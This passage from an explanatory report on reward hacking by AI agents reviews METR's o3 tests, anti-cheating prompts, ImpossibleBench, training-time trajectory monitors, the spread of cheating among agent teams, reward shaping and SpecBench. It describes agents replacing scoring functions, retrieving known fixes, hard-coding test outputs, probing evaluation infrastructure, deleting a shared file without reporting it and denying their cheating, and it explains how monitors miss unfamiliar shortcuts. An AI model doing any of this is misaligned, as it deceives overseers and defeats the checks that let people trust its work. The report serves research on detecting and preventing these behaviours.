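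METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 provided early evidence that agents would exploit or tamper with scoring software to pass a task. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed and disabled part of the timing so that its program seemed almost infinitely fast. In another, it replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

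o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, but the data can't distinguish between the possible reasons. Seeing the scoring function on RE-Bench may have given the model the idea of bypassing it. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

METR's scoring method also affected how it could look for cheating. RE-Bench scores have no fixed ceiling, so METR could start with runs whose scores were suspiciously high. That doesn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1. A hacked success there can get the same score as an honest one, so METR had another model read the outputs. Graded scores can therefore help the supervisor, whatever effect they have on the agent during training.

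Checking for high scores catches only successful hacks. After METR found suspicious scores in three groups of RE-Bench tasks, it read all of o3's runs on those tasks and found far more attempted hacks, many of which had failed.

The overlap between METR's two methods gives a rough idea of how many hacks both missed. On the runs where METR compared them, one method found three hacks and the other found four, with two in common. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate animal populations. Their formula gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 hacks, one more than the five METR found. The numbers are tiny, and the formula assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently. If some hacks are hard for both to find, the true total could be higher.

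Even people who read a run closely can disagree about what counts as a hack. In one task, o3 often looked for answers that it wrongly believed were available. METR counted this as hacking but acknowledged that the label is debatable, since the answers didn't exist.

### Telling agents not to cheat

A simple remedy would be to tell the agent which methods are off limits. METR tried this on an RE-Bench task, running o3 20 times with each of several instructions and counting how often its first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

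| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

With only 20 runs per instruction, the differences could easily be due to chance. For a result of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 85%. But none of the instructions came close to eliminating the problem. o3 also seems to have understood what users wanted. After o3 produced one plan to hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

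A larger experiment had more success with stronger instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. To pass, an agent had to obtain a secret string called a flag. Agents were supposed to find it by exploiting a weakness in a test system, but some searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the evaluation's files. With no special instruction, agents passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so agents solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly.

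The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure, so a supervisor who only monitored web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban stopped some models, but not others, from using planted solutions.

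Earlier audits had suggested that cheating on these tasks was much rarer. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs. That figure isn't directly comparable with 37.1%, which is a share of successful runs only, but the gap suggests that supervisors should audit current agents on their own tasks instead of relying on old estimates.

Asking the agent afterwards may not help either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. By contrast, METR learned a lot from o3 because the model usually described its hacks openly.

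### Tests that an honest agent cannot pass

Suppose the online shop's developers change one of their ten tests so that it expects the wrong postage, but leave the instructions unchanged. An agent that follows the instructions can pass only nine tests. To pass all ten, an agent has to write code that breaks the shop's pricing rules or tamper with the tests. A perfect score therefore proves a violation, and nobody has to read the code or trust a detector.

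Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini used this idea for ImpossibleBench, which contains impossible versions of common programming benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception.

Although ImpossibleBench makes cheating easy to measure, it doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But real test suites can also contain mistakes, and an agent then faces the same choice between passing the tests and following the instructions. The best response is to report the bad test, and supervisors who reward only passing runs penalize agents for doing that.

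### Watching how an agent reaches its answer

The Qwen team found that some of its coding agents passed tests by looking up existing fixes. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history, which might contain the answer, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then checked which suspicious behaviours were still associated with success. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed, compared with 41.5% of those in which agents tampered with the evaluation software and 72.3% of those in which they retrieved an existing solution.

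These figures show that training was more likely to reinforce retrieving solutions than tampering. Agents retrieved solutions in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed more often than average, so training on test results alone would tend to make retrieval more common. The figures don't show that tampering lowered the chance of success, since agents may have tampered mostly when they were stuck.

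The team therefore built a monitor that examines the whole trajectory of each attempt during training. It records the agent's commands, network access, use of the project's version history, the files it opened and edited, and the final repair. It then compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix. For each pattern, the list specifies the evidence to look for, the information the agent could gain and how to respond. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training process lowers its reward.

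Agents can find new shortcuts as they improve, so the team updates the list throughout training. It regularly samples attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. A separate reviewing agent reads the sample, and the team adds any new shortcut that recurs. The sample includes attempts that passed without setting off the monitor, because a successful hack that the list doesn't cover would be among them.

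The results on three software benchmarks were as follows. The team reports the first two columns of results, and their sum gives the last:

| Benchmark | Clean successes | Hacked successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
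| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The ordinary pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, even though clean successes increased. A supervisor who looked only at test results would have picked the model trained without the monitor.

But the team counts a success as clean if it passes the tests without setting off the monitor, so a hack that matches no known pattern counts as clean. Training also penalised agents for matching those patterns, so some of the improvement could come from agents switching to shortcuts the monitor can't recognise. The reviewing agent reduces this risk, but it can miss hacks too. A human audit of a random sample of clean successes would be better evidence.

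METR warned in 2025 that if developers punish every hack a monitor catches, they may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. METR suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring system and then fixing them. This keeps the monitor out of the reward, but developers can't remove every source of outside information from tasks that need internet access.

Whether looking up a fix is wrong also depends on what the supervisor wants. Developers training an agent to solve new problems have good reason to discourage it. The online shop might be happy if its agent found a reliable published fix. NIST defines cheating on evaluations by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule.

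The problem remains common in evaluations. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. When evaluators block one source, agents sometimes look for another. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to the tests they were taking. In such cases the monitor has to cover everything the agent can reach, including systems outside the task.

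### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models on the same set of tasks and measures how often an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating that covers 11 environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Measuring the free space would have been easy but would not have revealed the damage.

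The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although the models faced the same scenarios. How often an agent cheats therefore depends heavily on the model as well as the task. The tracker can't show why the rates differ, because developers train their models in many different ways.

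Even when the rate is low, the remaining cases can also be hard to find. At Astra's rate, only about 11% of the flags raised by the detector in the earlier base-rate example would be correct, compared with 96% at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate.

### When agents see each other's work

Gray Swan's rates may not apply to agents that work in teams and read each other's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem that contained one faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

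In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. A follow-up traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents shown this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents shown an empty record without it. Describing how the check worked seems to have been enough to make some agents treat passing it as more important than following the rule.

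Cheating then spread through the shared record of submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations, and the experiments support both. Agents may take the record as permission to cheat, or they may simply learn from it how to cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This suggests that permission mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because it was the only working example they had.

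In one experiment, good detection did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record showed nearly all of the cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. The system left rejected cheats where other agents could read them, which gave those agents a method to copy. Removing rejected cheats from the record would be a sensible precaution.

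Warnings from honest agents helped more. After one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 teammates cheated if nobody warned them. That fell to 12 after one message that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two messages. Warnings worked much less well when the record labeled the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. It is therefore important to warn agents before a faulty test has approved anything.

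The effect could carry over to another task. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The 70% figure fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so starting afresh may limit the spread.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every problem also had a faulty test that honest code could not pass, so the cheating rates would probably be lower with sound tests. The rates also varied between problems. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when nobody gave a warning. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

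## Whether more frequent rewards make an agent easier to oversee

Developers may not be able to make agents easier to supervise just by rewarding them more often. Wang and colleagues expect denser rewards to reduce reward hacking, while Yang and colleagues expect them to give agents more to exploit. The most direct experiment so far found that reward frequency made almost no difference. Other studies suggest that developers should focus more on what they reward than on how often they reward it.

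### Ways to make a reward denser

The simplest way to reward an agent more often is partial credit, such as the tenth of a point that the online shop's developers could give for each test passed. Where there are no tests, developers can sometimes measure how close an output is to a target. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a particular film quotation and scored each attempt by its edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn it into the quotation.

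Developers can also give the agent a bonus during the task whenever it makes progress. Lean keeps a list of the goals a proof still has to establish, so *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gave its agent a small bonus each time the list got shorter.

If no rule can measure progress, developers can train a second model to score each step. Such a model is called a process reward model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on human judgements of whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct. These judgements are expensive, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, did without them. Their model gives each step a score r̂ between −1 and 1, and training reduces the gap between the sum of the scores and the task's final reward R:

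error = (r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₙ − R)²

The step scores only have to add up to the attempt's total reward. If an attempt has two steps and earns a reward of 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.1 and 0.9. The model has to infer which steps matter by comparing many attempts, and the result can be wrong.

Dense rewards can teach an agent things that a sparse reward never would. Before training, Qwen2-7B wrote the film quotation about 3.5% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing reward it made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced at first. The reward does have to be correct, and accurate partial credit was easy to define for their tasks, a known quotation and a single mathematical problem.

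### How an agent can farm a bonus

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing agent that learned to go in circles. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

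A supervisor who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent was an excellent racer. A few seconds of video would have shown otherwise, since most people know what a boat race should look like. The same kind of loop would be harder to recognise in a long log of software commands.

Reinforcement learning researchers had seen this problem before. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

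The shop's agent could do something similar if its developers gave it one point whenever a failing test began to pass. It could repair the function, break it and repair it again, collecting points for each repair.

### Bonuses that make circling worthless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, set out the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier, which pays for progress without changing which policy is best. A good potential Φ(s) is a rough estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

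F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

For example, suppose the potential is the number of tests the shop's code passes, and γ is 1. The agent keeps cycling through three versions of the code. Version A passes no tests, B passes five and C passes eight.

| Change | Bonus for newly passing tests | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +5 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| B to C | +3 | 8 − 5 = +3 |
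| C to A | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Whole loop | +8 | 0 |

The simple bonus pays 8 points per loop, and the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely. With potentials, the loop earns nothing because each potential is added once and subtracted once:

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

The same cancellation works for any path. If an agent starts in state s₀ and reaches state s_T after T steps, its discounted bonuses add up to

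γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, all completed attempts from the same start receive the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), whichever states they pass through. Adding the same amount to every policy's return can't change which policy is best. Klassen derives the same result for individual actions. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action there remains the best. When γ is 1, the proof also assumes that every attempt eventually ends.

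Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. Giving a tenth of a point for each test passed is one such bonus, because the agent keeps the partial credit when the attempt ends. Suppose one agent always passes eight of the ten tests, while another passes all ten half of the time and none otherwise. With partial credit, the consistent agent averages 0.8 and the erratic one 0.5. With the all-or-nothing reward, the consistent agent gets 0 and the erratic one still averages 0.5. If the shop can use only fully correct code, partial credit therefore favours the wrong agent.

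A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged may also be useless. Some training methods use only the total reward of each attempt at a task and subtract the average across a group of attempts. If every attempt receives the same total bonus, this subtraction removes it. The bonus can help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that even then, its effectiveness depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards.

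Shaping also can't fix a flawed original reward, so a program that stores the ten expected prices would earn the maximum with or without the bonus. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, but in OpenAI's account, the points for hitting targets were the game's score. If that score was the original reward, adding a potential-based bonus would have left circling the lagoon just as attractive, and the developers would have needed a different reward, such as one for finishing the race.

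### Training the same model with sparse and dense rewards

These examples show that dense rewards can go wrong, but they don't compare a reasonable dense reward with a sparse one. Wong, Engels and Nanda make that comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems. Under the sparse reward, a program earned 3 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Under the dense reward, it earned 3 points times the share of tests it passed. Under both, it earned another half-point if it compiled.

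The researchers left a loophole in the task. The instructions said a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Some models wrote an empty function, while others checked only a few easy cases or printed the results without checking them. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if more responses exploited the loophole than solved the problem.

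Hacking became dominant slightly later under the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, hacking had reached about the same level under both rewards, and the dense reward produced only slightly more correct solutions. Unexpectedly, in two runs with dense rewards, one of them without the loophole, the model's responses suddenly grew until they hit the length limit. The researchers did not see this with the sparse reward.

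The result makes sense for this loophole because a fake test function can report that every test passed, so the hack earns the full reward with or without partial credit. Partial credit raises the reward for honest attempts that pass only some tests, but it doesn't close the loophole.

This is the best available evidence on reward density alone, but it comes from one small model and one loophole, and ten runs could miss a modest effect. Both rewards arrived only after the model had finished its program. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, the experiment reduced spatial sparsity but not temporal sparsity, so it doesn't show what happens when developers reward individual steps. It also measured how often the model hacked, not how hard the hacks were to find. All the hacks redefined the same function, so a supervisor who knew about the loophole could have found them with a text search under either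 reward.

### How partial credit slows a hack down

Wong and colleagues found that the model discovered the loophole no later under the dense reward than under the sparse one. The small delay came afterwards, between the first hack and the point where hacking became dominant. The training method offers a likely explanation. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs, and the method calculates an advantage for each:

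advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

This example assumes a full score of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. It uses the population standard deviation, which divides by 16. Programs with a larger positive advantage receive stronger reinforcement. Multiplying every reward by 3 or adding half a point to each would not change the advantages.

Here is how much reinforcement a single hack with a score of 1 would receive:

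| Scores of the other fifteen programs | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 3.87 |
| All 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 3.87 |
| Five each at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.62 |
| Seven at 1, eight at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When all the honest programs fail, the hack gets the largest advantage possible in a group of 16. If the honest programs instead earn varying amounts of partial credit, the hack's advantage is about a third smaller. This fits the finding that the first 50 hacks in a run had a lower average advantage under the dense reward.

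They suggest that partial credit does this by raising the group's mean, but the honest programs' scores also have to differ from one another. In the row where every other program scores 0.5, the mean rises but the standard deviation falls, so the hack's advantage stays at 3.87. With scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the programs scoring 0.6 have an advantage of 0.76, so training reinforces both them and the hack. When all fifteen score 0, each has an advantage of −0.26.

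The hack still scores highest in the group or ties with fully correct programs, so training keeps making hacking more common, though more slowly at first.

### Including easier problems

Honest successes reduce a hack's advantage more than partial credit does. If eight of the 16 programs get full marks, each gets an advantage of only 1, whether it is honest or a hack. More generally, if k of 16 programs score 1 and the rest score 0, each success gets

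advantage = √((16 − k) / k)

Including easier problems can produce more honest successes. Wong and colleagues compared three training sets of the same size, all with the all-or-nothing reward. Before training, the model solved 20% of problems in the hard set, 38% in the medium set and 49% in the easy set. Without measures against hacking, the model ended up hacking in all runs on the hard set and 60% of runs on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy set, a statistically significant difference.

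With ten runs per set, the difference between 100% and 60% could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). But it persisted with longer training, as doubling the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed their hacking rate. Even among runs that hacked, models trained on the easy set later scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems.

The formula suggests why this might work. On an average hard problem, about three of 16 programs succeed without hacking. One hack brings the total to four successes, each with an advantage of 1.73. On an average easy problem, eight programs succeed without hacking, and a hack has an advantage of only 0.88. These averages understate the difference, because a set with a 20% success rate can include many problems that the model never solves, and on those the first hack has an advantage of 3.87.

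Fewer attempts receive zero on easier problems, so the reward is less sparse even though the scoring rule stays the same. The result therefore gives some support to the view that sparse rewards encourage hacking, and the important factor seems to be how rarely honest work succeeds. But difficulty itself may explain the result, since Roth and colleagues found that harder games led to more hacking even when nobody was training the agents. Developers who want agents to solve hard problems can't avoid those problems forever, but they can start with easier ones and check for hacking before moving on.

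### When agents learn to please the step grader

Partial credit in the programming experiment came from the same tests as the sparse reward. A process reward model instead adds new judgements, which is the risk Yang and colleagues stress.

Liu and colleagues show this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product matching a description. They trained a small model using only the learned step scores. The average step reward rose steadily throughout training, but the share of successful purchases rose at first and then fell. Anyone who followed only the reward would have thought the agent was still improving.

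Their remedy uses the dense reward for exploration and the final outcome for learning. They briefly train a copy of the agent on step scores and let it try the task. They then discard the step scores, relabel the copy's attempts with the final rewards, and mix some of the best into the main agent's training data, as an eighth of each batch. An attempt that scores well on individual steps but ends with the wrong product therefore gets a low reward. On WebShop, this raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.1% to 70.6%. With a copy trained on final outcomes instead, the main agent reached only 64.1%, so the step scores did seem to lead to useful behaviour. These figures are averages over three runs that varied by several points. The method would not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the final reward.

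Cheng and colleagues blame much of this hacking on adding up the scores of successive steps. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.8 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −1. The total is 1.4, so training can reinforce the planning even though the solution fails. Two more such planning steps would raise the total to 3.0. In their experiments, models learned to write plans without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the models scored about 30% on mathematical benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training.

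The researchers instead value a solution by its weakest step. If step t comes no later than the weakest one, its value is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, rₙ)

Steps after the weakest one get a value of zero. In the example, the three planning steps all get −1, and adding more plans doesn't help. With this change, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The best model scored 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers, and it learned in about 30% as many training steps.

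But the weakest-step rule only delayed the hacking. Around step 270, the model began to give irrelevant answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The grader scored each part of a response using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Its scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The researchers could see this because they were still recording whether the answers were correct, although correctness did not affect the reward. Supervisors who use dense rewards should keep a similar independent measure of success.

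Supplying the correct answers to about 10% of the problems fixed this and raised the score to 53.3%. In a further run that still used those answers but doubled the weight of the step scores, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. Adding a reliable final check helps, but that check can also miss some errors.

### More precise credit for the wrong reward

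Another possible remedy is to identify more precisely which actions earned the reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using existing small grid worlds designed to study AI safety. The agent receives a reward, while a separate hidden score measures what the designers want.

One of these worlds is a simplified boat race in which the agent is supposed to complete laps of the track but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden score was close to 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. This gap did not exist before training, so optimising the reward produced it.

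Larger models sometimes did this without any training on the task. GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, but it kept doing so. A supervisor who read that reasoning would have had a clear warning, even though the frequent rewards suggested progress.

Çağatan and Zhao compared the standard training method, which used the total reward for each attempt, with GiGPO, which also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. They tried GiGPO in two other grid worlds. In one, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, but the agent loses points for this only when a supervisor is present. GiGPO led to the same behaviour as the standard method. The agents took the shortcut so early and so consistently that they never discovered the safe route, so GiGPO had no better action to compare with the shortcut. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this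 but did not prevent it.

In the other world, an agent has to cross an island without falling into the water. It loses a point for each step, and the attempt ends if it enters the water. Smaller models learned to walk straight into the water because they lost fewer points that way than by wandering around. GiGPO didn't fix this either. The observed and hidden scores are identical here, so the agents were not hacking the reward, but they still learned to fail quickly because of the frequent penalties.

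These environments are tiny, and the researchers did not test GiGPO on the boat race itself. Still, the results suggest that better credit assignment helps an agent learn without making it easier to oversee.

### When rewarding steps does help

Step-level supervision works best when the checks are reliable and measure something the final test misses. Li and Shi give a useful way to predict when it will help an agent learn. Suppose that an attempt's total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the final outcome, Φ measures progress and β sets its weight. In this formula, Φ can be any measure of progress, not only a potential of the kind that Ng and colleagues defined. The variance of the rewards within a group is then

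Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

If every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. The agent can then learn only if some attempts make more progress than others, so it is worth running a few before training to see whether they do.

This explains why the same idea worked for proofs but not for software repair. In Lean, failed attempts often closed different numbers of goals. With a bonus for each goal closed, a 4-billion-parameter model needed an average of 4.4 rounds of training to reach a 90% success rate, compared with 7.0 without the bonus. On the software tasks, Li and Shi wanted to reward the share of hidden tests passed, but every failed attempt passed none, so partial credit gave the model no more information than an all-or-nothing reward.

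Progress also has to correlate closely with success on the task. If developers reward good habits, such as reading a file before editing it, an agent may keep collecting that reward after it has learned everything useful from it. Finally, training has to change the model gradually enough to stay stable. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, three of five runs without the bonus collapsed under a fast training method. A slower method avoided the collapses but needed 19.2 rounds, while runs with the bonus needed 5.4 rounds and never collapsed.

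The Lean bonus could still have a loophole. If a rule rewards an agent whenever a goal disappears but doesn't penalize it when new goals appear, the agent might split one goal into many and collect a bonus for each. All the runs with the bonus reached a success rate close to 100%, so goal-splitting does not seem to have caused trouble on these fairly simple theorems. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to split goals.

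Li and Shi's most useful result for supervisors may be about penalties. It is often hard to tell whether an agent is making progress but easy to tell that it has deleted a database or called a customer outside business hours. A reward based on the final outcome does not penalise such actions if the agent completes the task. Li and Shi therefore used fixed rules to identify forbidden actions and penalised the agent for each one.

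On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the penalties reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not simply become passive. The success rate was 9.7% with penalties and 12.2% without them, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. With so few successes, the benchmark can't show whether penalties would hinder a more capable agent.

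Training with penalties alone fails because an agent can avoid them all by doing nothing. In Li and Shi's tests, the success rate fell to zero in every run. They recommend keeping the reward for completing the task, penalising specific actions instead of a lack of progress, and adding a small reward when the agent follows the rule. They also start training with a few examples of good behaviour, because an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives.

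The shop's developers could use this approach to penalise any edit to the test files. That rule would catch a form of cheating that a perfect test score can hide, and a program could enforce it without judging the quality of each step. But Li and Shi had to write their rules by hand, and this rule, like EvilGenie's check for edited test files, would miss stored answers.

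## How the length of a task affects oversight

The experiments on reward frequency used short tasks, such as writing one program or crossing a small grid. Agents now also take on projects that last for hours and produce tens of thousands of lines of code. Longer tasks are harder to oversee mainly when the checks don't grow with the work. Supervisors can add checks or divide the work into steps small enough to judge.

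### Why length is a separate problem

A task's length and the frequency of its rewards can vary independently. An agent that moves the online shop's website to a new system can get frequent feedback from tests, but supervising it involves difficulties that don't arise when an agent repairs one function.

Most obviously, a longer task gives the reviewer more output to read. At ten seconds per line, a reviewer would need about 14 hours to read 5,000 lines and more than 300 hours to read 110,000.

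The parts of a large program also have to work together. A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so 10 features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to work out which ones do.

More steps give an agent more chances to find an exploit. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of finding and using one. The chance of this happening at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% for 20 steps and 21% for 240. Real steps aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest steps would raise a false alarm in about 21% of honest runs with 240 steps.

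Mistakes can also surface long after the agent made them. The shop's agent might store parcel weights in grams, then hours later write a postage module that expects kilograms. Each part could pass its own tests, and nobody would notice until a customer placed an order. By then a lot of other code might depend on the wrong unit.

Long work can still be checked. Computers can verify very long formal proofs because a proof checker examines every step and how the steps fit together. Ordinary software tests cover much less.

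### What happens when the tests don't grow

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete systems from written specifications. The reference solutions range from a 1,500-line parser for JSON, a common data format, to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents can run a set of visible tests as often as they like, each of which covers a single feature. Hidden tests combine the features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test checks whether it can do all three in one query.

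The specifications already require the features to work together, and the reference solutions pass both the visible and hidden tests. A correct program should therefore score the same on both.

In roughly 2,000 runs, the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores grew with the length of the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short tasks had features that interacted awkwardly, and some long ones divided neatly into parts.

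The number of visible tests did not grow with the programs. Both the short and the long tasks had about 50 on average, so each test had to cover far more code in a long task:

| Task | Lines in reference solution | Visible tests | Lines per visible test | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | 1,500 | 45 | 33 | 178 |
| SQL database | 30,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 11 |
| C compiler | 50,000 | 46 | 1,087 | 299 |
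| Operating system kernel | 110,000 | 36 | 3,056 | 38 |

SpecBench therefore shows that the visible score becomes less reliable when the work gets longer but a supervisor spends about the same effort on checking. This makes oversight harder. The benchmark can't show whether the gap would still grow if the number of tests kept pace with the code.

Giving the agents more time did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. In an earlier experiment, reported in an appendix, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. They kept the tasks the same and varied the number of rounds of improvement. After 10 rounds, 26.4% of tasks showed a speed-up in the visible test but none in realistic use. After 100 rounds, 57.8% did. Part of this rise may be unavoidable, because an agent can't show a misleading improvement until it has improved the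 visible score.

### Cheating, or failing to fit the parts together

Zhao and colleagues describe the whole gap as reward hacking. One of their examples clearly fits that description. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

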